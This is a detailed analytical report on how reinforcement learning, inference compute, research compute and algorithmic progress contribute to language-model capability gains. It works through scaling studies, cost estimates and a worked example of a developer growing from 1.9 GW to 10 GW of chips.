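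### How RL uses compute, and where it levels off

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studied how RL performance grows with compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems.

In the standard setup, the model writes 16 attempts at each problem, and the training software reinforces those that score above the average for that problem. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Most of the compute goes into writing the attempts. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 chips wrote attempts and 16 updated the weights.

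The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and measured the share of attempts that solved them. This pass rate, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. For the team's best recipe, *B* was about 2, which gives these results:

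| RL compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---:|---:|
| *C*ₘ | 50% |
| 2 × *C*ₘ | 80% |
| 5.3 × *C*ₘ | 97% |
| 28 × *C*ₘ | 99.9% |

From the midpoint, 5.3 times the compute nearly doubles the gain, but another 5.3-fold increase adds only about three percentage points. The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so a developer can raise the ceiling by changing either one.

A larger model had a much higher ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, an MoE model from Meta, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Longer outputs and larger batches (more attempts for the model to learn from at each step) also raised the ceiling, but both slowed progress at first, so a developer that judged them by a short trial would have rejected them. The rule for turning scores into weight changes also affected the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer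 raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe.

Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling, including how the software averages and rescales the scores and how it keeps chips from sitting idle waiting for one another. The division isn't exact, because the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was in place, but still helped Scout.

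Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half, which was heading towards a ceiling of about 0.65. An ordinary power law fitted to the same points predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. However, at 10% utilisation the run used roughly 9 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the 1.9 GW training run in the worked example. The researchers also tested the model on problems much like those it had trained on.

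### Ord's estimate and the replies

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) used the o1 charts to compare RL compute with thinking time. Ord judged that both axes covered a hundredfold increase. Over that range, the score rose from about 20% to 80% with more thinking time, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL. Because the RL line was about half as steep, he concluded that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes 100 times the thinking time or 10,000 times the RL compute.

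The second figure is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times the RL compute. Ord's other evidence is a chart for o3, o1's successor, on which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which implies about 7,400 times. The difference hardly matters for the worked example, because 5.3 times the RL compute would add 11 or 12 points in the middle of the range at either rate, and 5.3 times the thinking time would add about 22.

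Ord also estimated that it would take a million times the RL compute to match one of the early jumps between GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. This estimate is much less certain. It combines the slopes from the charts with a separate rule of thumb, that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about 100 times the training compute, and an error in either one compounds with each tenfold increase.

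Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objected that the evidence was only a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also make the RL line steeper. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as a common older one. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient in 2024, when RL was still a small part of its training bill.

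In the comments under *How well does RL scale*, a copy of the essay on a discussion forum, another reader argued that RL and thinking time aren't interchangeable, because thinking longer raises a model's score only up to a limit, and RL raises that limit. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but said most of RL's benefit comes from that longer reasoning. To get that benefit, a developer has to pay for the RL and then for the longer answers.

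Another reader pointed out that Ord's explanation doesn't account for the lower slope on the chart. Ord had attributed RL's poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt, which he estimates is less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as in pretraining. For the slope to be lower, RL has to become less efficient as it goes on. If it were always worse by the same factor, the line would move sideways without becoming less steep.

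Ord accepted this and suggested how it could happen. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the model's attempts grew steadily longer, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If attempts keep growing like this, total compute rises with the square of the number of training steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps, which alone would halve the slope. The reader guessed that RL would need 1,000 to 10,000 times the compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, not the million times Ord thought.

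### What the 2026 tests add

Experiments in 2026 supported the straight-line pattern over the ranges they covered. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the model's accuracy on its training problems rose in a straight line against the logarithm of RL steps, and that accuracy on problems outside the training set also rose smoothly. But Meta counted steps rather than FLOP, so if the model's attempts grew longer during training, as DeepSeek's did, the returns to compute were lower than the chart suggests.

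Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports gains from RL at a larger scale. Cursor, which makes programming tools, gave its coding model 20 times as much RL as the previous version, starting from the same pretrained model. Post-training used more compute than pretraining had, and scores on Cursor's own coding benchmark kept rising. Cursor was promoting the model and the benchmark is private, so the results show that RL still helped at that scale, but not how efficiently.

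Pretraining and RL also complement each other. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess, because small models can learn it with little compute and software can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning, and then used RL on chess puzzles. The lower a model's pretraining loss, the higher its score after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. According to Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor also found that lowering the pretraining loss of its commercial model improved the model's results after RL.

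In the worked example, the 26% cut in reducible loss is more valuable than it looks because it also gives RL a better starting point.

How to divide the budget is less clear. Under Shen and colleagues' fitted law, the best share for RL is about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million, and the share appears to keep rising with the budget. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for RL rises at first and then falls, and pretraining always gets the most. Shen and colleagues' forecasts stop at 10²¹ FLOP, about a millionth of the 1.9 GW run, so a large developer can't rely on either result to divide its budget.

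RL may also narrow what a model can do. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train two open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. After RL, a model often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, because it had settled on fewer ways of solving them. However, on a planning task that Qwen3 had rarely managed before, its success rate rose both on one attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

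Cheng and colleagues also checked whether curves fitted early in a run predicted its later results. The forecasts' reliability varied with the training problems and the subject of the test. A developer can therefore forecast a mathematics score after mathematics training with some confidence, but has much less evidence for forecasting performance on general office work.

### Why early RL growth was cheap

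Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. A developer could multiply such a small amount by ten without noticing much difference in the total bill. If RL makes up a share *s* of training compute and the developer multiplies RL by *k*, total training compute grows by a factor of:

1 + *s*(*k* − 1)

The table gives the result for a tenfold increase in RL. The third column shows the growth in chip time at 10% utilisation for RL and 40% for pretraining, as before.

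| RL's share before | Growth in total FLOP | Growth in total chip time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 1.35 times |
| 5% | 1.45 times | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 5.5 times | 8.2 times |

In the worked example, the formula gives very different results for the two larger shares. The 1.9 GW run used 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the 10 GW fleet with the same mix of chips can do 7.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

- **RL at 5%.** RL used 0.075 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Ten times that is 0.75 × 10²⁷, which leaves about 7.1 × 10²⁷ for pretraining, five times as much as before. The developer can scale up both.
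- **RL at 50%.** RL used 0.75 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Ten times that is 7.5 × 10²⁷, nearly the whole of the new run. Only 0.4 × 10²⁷ is left for pretraining, about half of what it had before.

By Ord's reading of the o1 chart, the tenfold increase in RL adds about 16 points in both cases. That increase is a small addition in the first case, but in the second it takes up almost the entire build-out and leaves the developer with a weaker pretrained model. If the developer kept pretraining and RL equal in size, it could increase RL only 5.3-fold, which would add about 12 points.

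The period in which RL can grow without adding much to total training compute can end quickly. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, RL compute would grow from a hundredth of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months, while total training compute would only double. The next tenfold increase in RL would multiply the total by 5.5. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the model's RL compute had reached the level of its pretraining compute by July 2025.

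A developer with 5.3 times the compute can still do 5.3 times as much RL, and Cursor's model kept improving after RL had overtaken pretraining, so Ord's conclusion that RL was close to the end of its useful growth goes too far. But RL can no longer grow much faster than the developer's total compute, so the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what RL will add during a build-out.

### Whether progress sped up

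If RL and thinking time added a new source of improvement in late 2024, measures of ability should have started rising faster around then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for this speed-up in four measures. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the results of earlier models, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each curve predicted the results of models from the next six months.

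| Measure | Faster progress? |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Yes |
| An index of several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| An index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks | No |

On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single line for all models predicted best.

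WeirdML V2 may be the exception because it gives a model only five tries at submitting working code and no outside tools, and because developers hadn't aimed their RL at anything like it. The three measures that sped up lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and RL works well. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

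The timing of the speedup fits RL and longer thinking, but Epoch couldn't tell how much each contributed. Within a few months, developers began using more RL, letting models write out their reasoning, and spending more compute on each answer. Nearly every reasoning model has all three changes, so comparing these models with older ones measures only the combined effect. Epoch also couldn't determine how fast progress had become, because several curves showing gradual acceleration predicted the data almost as well as the two lines did.

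Separating the causes would require comparing models that differ in only one of them, such as the same model with and without extra RL, tested with the same number of tokens. Ord made a rough comparison of this kind with the first reasoning models. RL improved the score even at a fixed length of reasoning, but most of the gain came from reasoning about 30 times as long.

### What thinking time costs

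One commenter on Ord's essay gave GPT-5's price as $10 per million output tokens. At that price, a 1,000-token answer costs 1 cent and a 30,000-token answer costs 30 cents, so a billion answers would cost $10 million at the shorter length and $300 million at the longer. Unlike the cost of a training run, this cost rises with the number of questions people ask.

A developer that wants a better score can therefore compare the cost of more RL with the cost of more thinking time. By Ord's rule, ten times the RL improves the score about as much as tripling the thinking time. If the model uses 10,000 tokens per answer, tripling them adds 20 cents to each answer. The 1.9 GW training run costs about $2.1 billion. If cost is proportional to FLOP, ten times the RL adds about $0.95 billion when RL starts at 5% of the run, and about $9.5 billion when it starts at 50%. The extra RL pays for itself after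 about 5 billion answers in the first case and 47 billion in the second. These figures use the price of tokens. The developer's own cost is probably lower, which would raise the break-even points.

Developers can also train models to think more briefly. Meta penalized Muse Spark for long reasoning during RL. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again to reach higher scores. Meta also runs several copies of the model at once on a hard problem. This reduces waiting time, but the developer still pays for every copy's tokens.

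The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell roughly threefold, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. The true decline may be slower, because small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

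Cheaper answers help less if the developer uses the savings to make each new model think longer. Ord doubts that customers will pay for the longer thinking. Many people pay about $20 a month for a chatbot, and he thinks ordinary users would spend at most about $10 a day in the near future. That would allow one more tenfold increase in cost per question, after which thinking time could grow only as fast as token prices fall. Another commenter expects customers to pay far more once models can finish longer and more valuable tasks, which Ord finds more plausible for businesses, particularly in programming.

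## Separating compute from better methods and data

A developer that builds a bigger cluster and then releases a better model hasn't shown that the cluster made the model better, because it also cleans its training data, changes the model's design and improves its RL between models. A chart of scores against compute includes the gains from those other changes, so it overstates how much the extra chips contributed.

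The cleanest way to isolate the effect of compute would be to run the 10 GW training job in the worked example with the methods and data of 2025. No developer would spend billions of dollars on a deliberately outdated model, so researchers have to isolate the effect statistically or with much smaller experiments.

### Effective compute

Suppose a developer trains several models with the same methods and data, and plots their ability against training compute as a rising curve. A better method moves the curve to the left, because the same ability takes less compute. If it takes a third as much, the efficiency gain is 3.

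effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

A developer with 5.3 times the compute and methods three times as efficient has about 16 times the effective compute, meaning it would have needed about 16 times the compute to build the same model with the old methods. Epoch AI calls this growth in efficiency "software progress" and includes better data as well as better algorithms.

The definition works best when the whole curve moves sideways without changing slope, so that small and large developers gain the same factor. It works less well for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's output. With distillation, reaching an existing level of ability takes much less compute, but the developer can't go beyond the larger model.

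### Compute and efficiency in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They explained each model's score on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, with this regression:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + *b* log₁₀ *C* + period + developer + model

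The left side of the equation is the log-odds of a right answer, which turns the S-shaped curve of scores into a straight line. The period term is the same for every model released at about the same time, so it captures improvements shared across the field. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, which the paper's title calls "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to the individual model.

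The slope *b* was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. Dividing any other term by *b* gives the equivalent increase in compute as a power of ten. The last period's term was 0.69, and 10 to the power of 0.69 ÷ 0.79 is about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times the compute to match the score of a similar model from late 2024.

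| Source of the difference | Equivalent compute |
|---|---:|
| Training compute of the best model, first period to last | about 5,000 times |
| Improvements shared by the whole field | 7.5 times |
| Most efficient developer compared with small developers | 61 times |
| Efficient and inefficient models from the same developer | 41 times |

The last row compares the 90th percentile with the 10th, after removing the effects of period and developer. A company can therefore waste more compute on one disappointing model than it would save from two years of progress shared across the field.

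For the best models, however, compute outweighed everything else. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to it. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a score of 30.2%, and the best in the last was GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. Their regression divides the rise like this:

| Contribution | Change in log-odds |
|---|---:|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared improvements | +0.7 |
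| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute predicted, so compute accounts for more than 100% of the rise. But its compute figure, 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, is an outside estimate and looks too high. Epoch AI's ranges for the model's chips and training time, given earlier, imply between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. With the same slope, those figures would reduce compute's share to between 70% and 90% of the rise. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without outside estimates of compute, and compute remained the largest factor at the frontier.

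Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between developers explained 14%, and differences specific to individual models explained 47%. Compute matters much more at the frontier because the top models differ so much in size.

In the worked example, 5.3 times the compute adds 0.57 to the log-odds. The result depends on which models set the slope:

| Models used for the slope | Slope | From 50% | From 90% |
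|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 64% | 94% |
| Major developers, smaller models | 1.10 | 69% | 95% |
| Major developers, larger models | 0.47 | 58% | 93% |

The last row may be the best guide for a developer with gigawatts of chips, though it is based on only 61 models. The earlier example of the S-shaped curve, in which a score rose from 50% to 81%, used an invented slope. Even the steepest slope in this table is little more than half that value.

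These results describe the period before reasoning models became dominant. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't record the compute these models use while thinking. They calculated training compute from parameters and tokens, which captures little of the compute a model uses for attempts during RL. If a company used a lot of that compute, it would count as secret sauce in the regression. On MATH Level 5, where developers have focused much of their post-training, the shared gain was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the spread between models from the same developer was 186-fold.

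### Whether small budgets catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicts that models built on small budgets will approach the performance of the best models. This seems to contradict the regression, although Thompson worked on both studies.

A research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) describes a calculation comparing two developers that start with the same training budget of $1,000 a year. One keeps its budget fixed, while the other increases it 3.6-fold annually. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods. The developer with the growing budget pulls ahead at first, but the loss curve flattens as compute grows, so the other eventually closes most of the gap.

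A simpler case shows why. Suppose one developer always has ten times the effective compute of another, and both triple theirs every year. By the scaling law used earlier, the leader's reducible loss is always 34% below the follower's. But both losses shrink by about 18% a year, so the gap between them does too. After five years the gap is 38% of what it was, even though the leader still has ten times the effective compute.

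Whether customers would notice the remaining difference depends on what they want from a model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes all three of the first study's authors, proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, apart from some unusual curves. Time horizons grow much faster than that, so the richer developer keeps its lead on them.

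Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two programmers. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right each time. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so cheap models will eventually serve this programmer almost as well as expensive ones. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible and will always benefit from a stronger model.

The regression explains who leads at a given moment, while the meek-models argument is about how long a lead lasts. Mertens and colleagues also found small models catching up with older large ones. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Some of this drop came from distillation, and a distilled model's compute total usually leaves out the compute used to train its teacher.

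The studies differ on how freely improvements spread. The meek-models calculation assumes both developers use the same methods. In the regression, about half of the 50-fold saving came from advantages specific to one company, which a rival may not be able to copy. Slower copying would delay catching up, but Fogelson and colleagues show that it wouldn't stop a rival from catching up eventually, as long as some improvements continue to spread.

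### How fast methods and data improve

Researchers usually express software progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the best-known estimates, a threefold fall per year. Epoch AI's survey of the evidence also includes two 2025 studies, one by Ho and other colleagues and one by Scher.

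| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, with post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found works out at about 3.5 times a year, near the low end of the table.

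The ranges are wide because few models have known compute and comparable scores. One method is to compare models of equal ability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach that ability falls. With only a few models, this can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

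The other method fits a formula to many models at once, so the result depends on the formula. Ho's 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

Estimates that agree can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress, all three- to fourfold a year, measure different things. Two concern the compute needed to train a model, and the third the compute needed to run one.

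Much of the progress probably comes from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that cleaner text and text written by other models explain more of the gain than new model designs do. Patel and Han (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by comparing model recipes and training texts from 2019 with newer ones. GPT-2's training text, about 9 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections draw on the whole web, and their makers train software to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

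These estimates matter a great deal for the build-out. Suppose the developer reaches 10 GW at the end of 2029, up from 1.9 GW four years earlier, and the final training run still uses the same share of the fleet. The table uses logarithms to measure compute's share of the growth, so each doubling counts equally.

| Software progress per year | Over four years | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share |
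|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 16 times | 85 times | 38% |
| 3 times | 81 times | 430 times | 28% |
| 10 times | 10,000 times | 53,000 times | 15% |

Compute would therefore contribute much less to this developer's progress than the 80–90% in the regression. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that better methods account for perhaps 60–80% of current progress. The regression and the example can both be right, because the best models in the regression differed 5,000-fold in compute and came out less than two years apart, while the developer's compute grows only 5.3-fold in four years. A developer can't use a share measured when compute was growing very fast to predict how much of its next improvement will come from chips.

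### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Some methods save little compute in a small model and a great deal in a large one, so a developer needs more chips to benefit from them. The table does not account for this interaction between compute and methods.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's team estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern model, removed newer features one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed. Most features saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but all the features together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because their effects partly overlapped.

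The team then trained models of different sizes with two designs. The older one, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads a text one token at a time. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can process all the tokens of a training text at once, and nearly all current language models use it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

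Extending these curves to 2023's training runs gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---:|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| Chinchilla's split between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute in larger training runs. Someone training a very small model would have gained less than 100-fold from all the methods and data of the period.

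The result means that a measured rate of software progress depends on which architecture is the baseline. Compared with LSTMs, Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design seem to become 63% more efficient every year, simply because developers keep making them larger. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold, so that comparison shows no progress over time. A developer that already uses Transformers can't gain again from replacing LSTMs.

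*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a formula in which *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute:

ability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose a model's ability is the square of the smaller of two numbers, *A* for methods and *T* for compute. If both are 4, ability is 16. Raising *A* to 100 changes nothing, because *T* is still the smaller number. If *T* then doubles to 8, ability quadruples to 64. A larger cluster can therefore produce gains from methods that researchers found years earlier, and there is no single right way to divide the credit between compute and methods.

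The evidence for this effect is only suggestive. Gundlach's team trained Transformers with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the curves by several orders of magnitude. Ho's 2024 study found only negligible changes in the slope of the scaling law. In the MMLU-Pro regression, the slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as Gundlach's team would expect, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Developers may also have caused part of the pattern, since companies that plan to buy more chips have good reason to look for methods that work best on large clusters.

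This means the 10 GW developer in the worked example could gain somewhat more than the scaling law predicts, if some of its newer methods are still becoming more useful with size. It also means software progress could slow if the build-out stalls.

### Whether more research compute finds better methods

The chips that don't train the final model also contribute to it, because researchers need them to test ideas. Many ideas that improve a small model don't work in a large one, so some tests have to be large and expensive.

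In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a simple model in which research labour and research compute together set the speed of software progress:

speed ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵

In the worked example, if research keeps its share of the fleet, it gets 5.3 times the compute, which makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast with the same staff. A threefold gain each year would become about a tenfold gain. That is probably too optimistic, because the formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. OpenAI's and Anthropic's research budgets grew quickly in 2024 and 2025, and part of that growth may only have kept progress from slowing.

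The formula also shows how much more productive AI would have to make labour to replace the extra chips. Labour would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of progress without more compute. *Anthropic researcher uplift* (2026) gives the same figure as a guess for Anthropic. To match the effect of 5.3 times the research compute, labour would have to become 3.9 times as productive.

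That assumes labour can at least partly replace compute. If researchers need a fixed amount of compute to test each idea, more labour soon stops helping, because untested ideas pile up. If they can use the extra labour to design tests that need less compute, or to choose ideas more carefully, they can do more with the same chips.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4.

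*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and it saw nothing likely to stop a further speed-up over the next year. If METR is right, a developer can improve its models faster without increasing its training compute any faster.

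Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The measurements also mainly cover tasks with clear answers.

Tadepalli objects that METR ruled out training compute but not research compute. When AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas, a sensible company also doubles the compute for testing them. By the formula, AI then accounts for only 55% of the combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI and 36% to research compute.

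Anthropic had more compute to use. Josh You estimates that its total spending grew about fourfold a year. If its research compute grew as fast, that alone would almost double the pace of progress in a year, according to the formula. But spending had also been growing quickly before the speed-up, so growth in compute can't easily explain why progress accelerated when it did.

Tadepalli's split also depends on the price of extra compute. If each doubling of research compute made the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive, a company would add much less compute, and AI's share would return to METR's 80%. That could happen when chips are scarce and a company has to divert them from serving paying customers.

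The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause, since AI assistance may have started the speed-up while the extra chips let Anthropic take advantage of it. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. If that continues, Anthropic may spend more time on experiments than on writing code, and the supply of research compute will matter more.

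### Chinese developers as a check

Chinese companies have had less compute than the leading US developers, yet their best models trail by only some months. This might seem to show that compute hardly matters. A simple calculation shows that it need not. If a developer has 1/*R* of the leader's effective compute and increases its own by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches the leader's present level after:

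lag in years = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

A developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is about 25 months behind if effective compute grows threefold a year, and 12 months behind if it grows tenfold. At the faster rate, a developer six months behind has about a third of the leader's effective compute. Large differences in compute can therefore produce short lags when methods improve quickly.

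Followers can also shorten the lag by copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways to compete with less compute: improving methods faster than the leader, replicating the leader's methods, and training on the output of the leader's models. Only the first can put a follower ahead. It helps only if the leader can't adopt the same improvements, because a method that benefits both equally doesn't change the gap in effective compute.

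DeepSeek came close to o1 within months, which Epoch thinks was due to fast software progress and probably distillation. The MMLU-Pro regression, which excludes reasoning models, gives little sign that DeepSeek's own methods were unusually efficient. Among the larger models from major developers, DeepSeek's estimated efficiency was almost the same as Google's.

If the developer in the worked example gets 5.3 times the compute of a rival with equally good methods, the same formula gives the time the rival will need to match the developer's present model. This is about nine months if the rival's effective compute grows tenfold a year, or about 18 months if it triples each year.

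## Checking the estimate against past jumps in compute

Developers have made several large jumps in training compute since 2023. Each jump is a rough test of the estimate, because the reasoning used to predict the gain from 1.9 to 10 GW should also predict how much the resulting models improved.

The best test would compare each model's final loss with the loss its developer forecast, but the leading developers publish neither figure, so outsiders have to use test scores. Epoch AI gives ECI scores for more than 150 models released up to August 2026. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but Epoch AI treats it as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is the same amount of progress anywhere on it.

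### How many points extra compute adds

Meta's three Llama 3.1 models give a rough estimate of how many ECI points a given increase in compute adds. Meta released them on the same day and trained them with nearly the same methods on about the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size.

| Model | Compute, relative to the smallest | ECI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 115.4 |
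| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.8 | 125.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 129.0 |

Across the whole family, ten times the compute adds about 8 points on average. The gain per tenfold increase is about 11 points between the two smaller models and 5 between the two larger ones. These figures are rough, because Epoch's 90% range for the smallest model alone is 17 points wide.

At this rate, the 5.3-fold increase in compute in the worked example would add about 6 points, with a range of 3 to 8. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so 6 points is about five months of recent progress.

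When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 6 points would lengthen a 40-hour horizon to about 90 hours. That falls between the two earlier estimates, 54 hours from the compounding formula and 400 hours from METR's trend.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI's ranges for its chips and training time imply that training used 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6 to 28 times GPT-4's compute. That increase was smaller than the hundredfold jumps between earlier GPT generations. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5.

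GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the index and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, a gain of 11.4 points. The extra compute alone predicts a gain of 6 to 12 points, so by this measure GPT-4.5 improved about as much as expected.

But OpenAI also had two years of better methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they should have added another 7 or 8 points, for a total of 14 to 19. GPT-4.5 fell short of that, and it also did worse than its compute predicted in the regression on MMLU-Pro scores. The shortfall could still be measurement error, because Epoch's 90% range for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

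GPT-4.5 did less well against the rivals customers compared it with. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, a smaller model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. On the overall index, GPT-4.5 was 3 points ahead of that model, and ahead of every other model that didn't reason at length. But OpenAI's own o1, which did reason at length, had scored higher ten weeks earlier, at 142.7.

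The evidence therefore shows that the model fell short of expectations, but only weakly suggests that it performed worse than the scaling law predicted. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its forecast of the model's loss alongside the actual loss.

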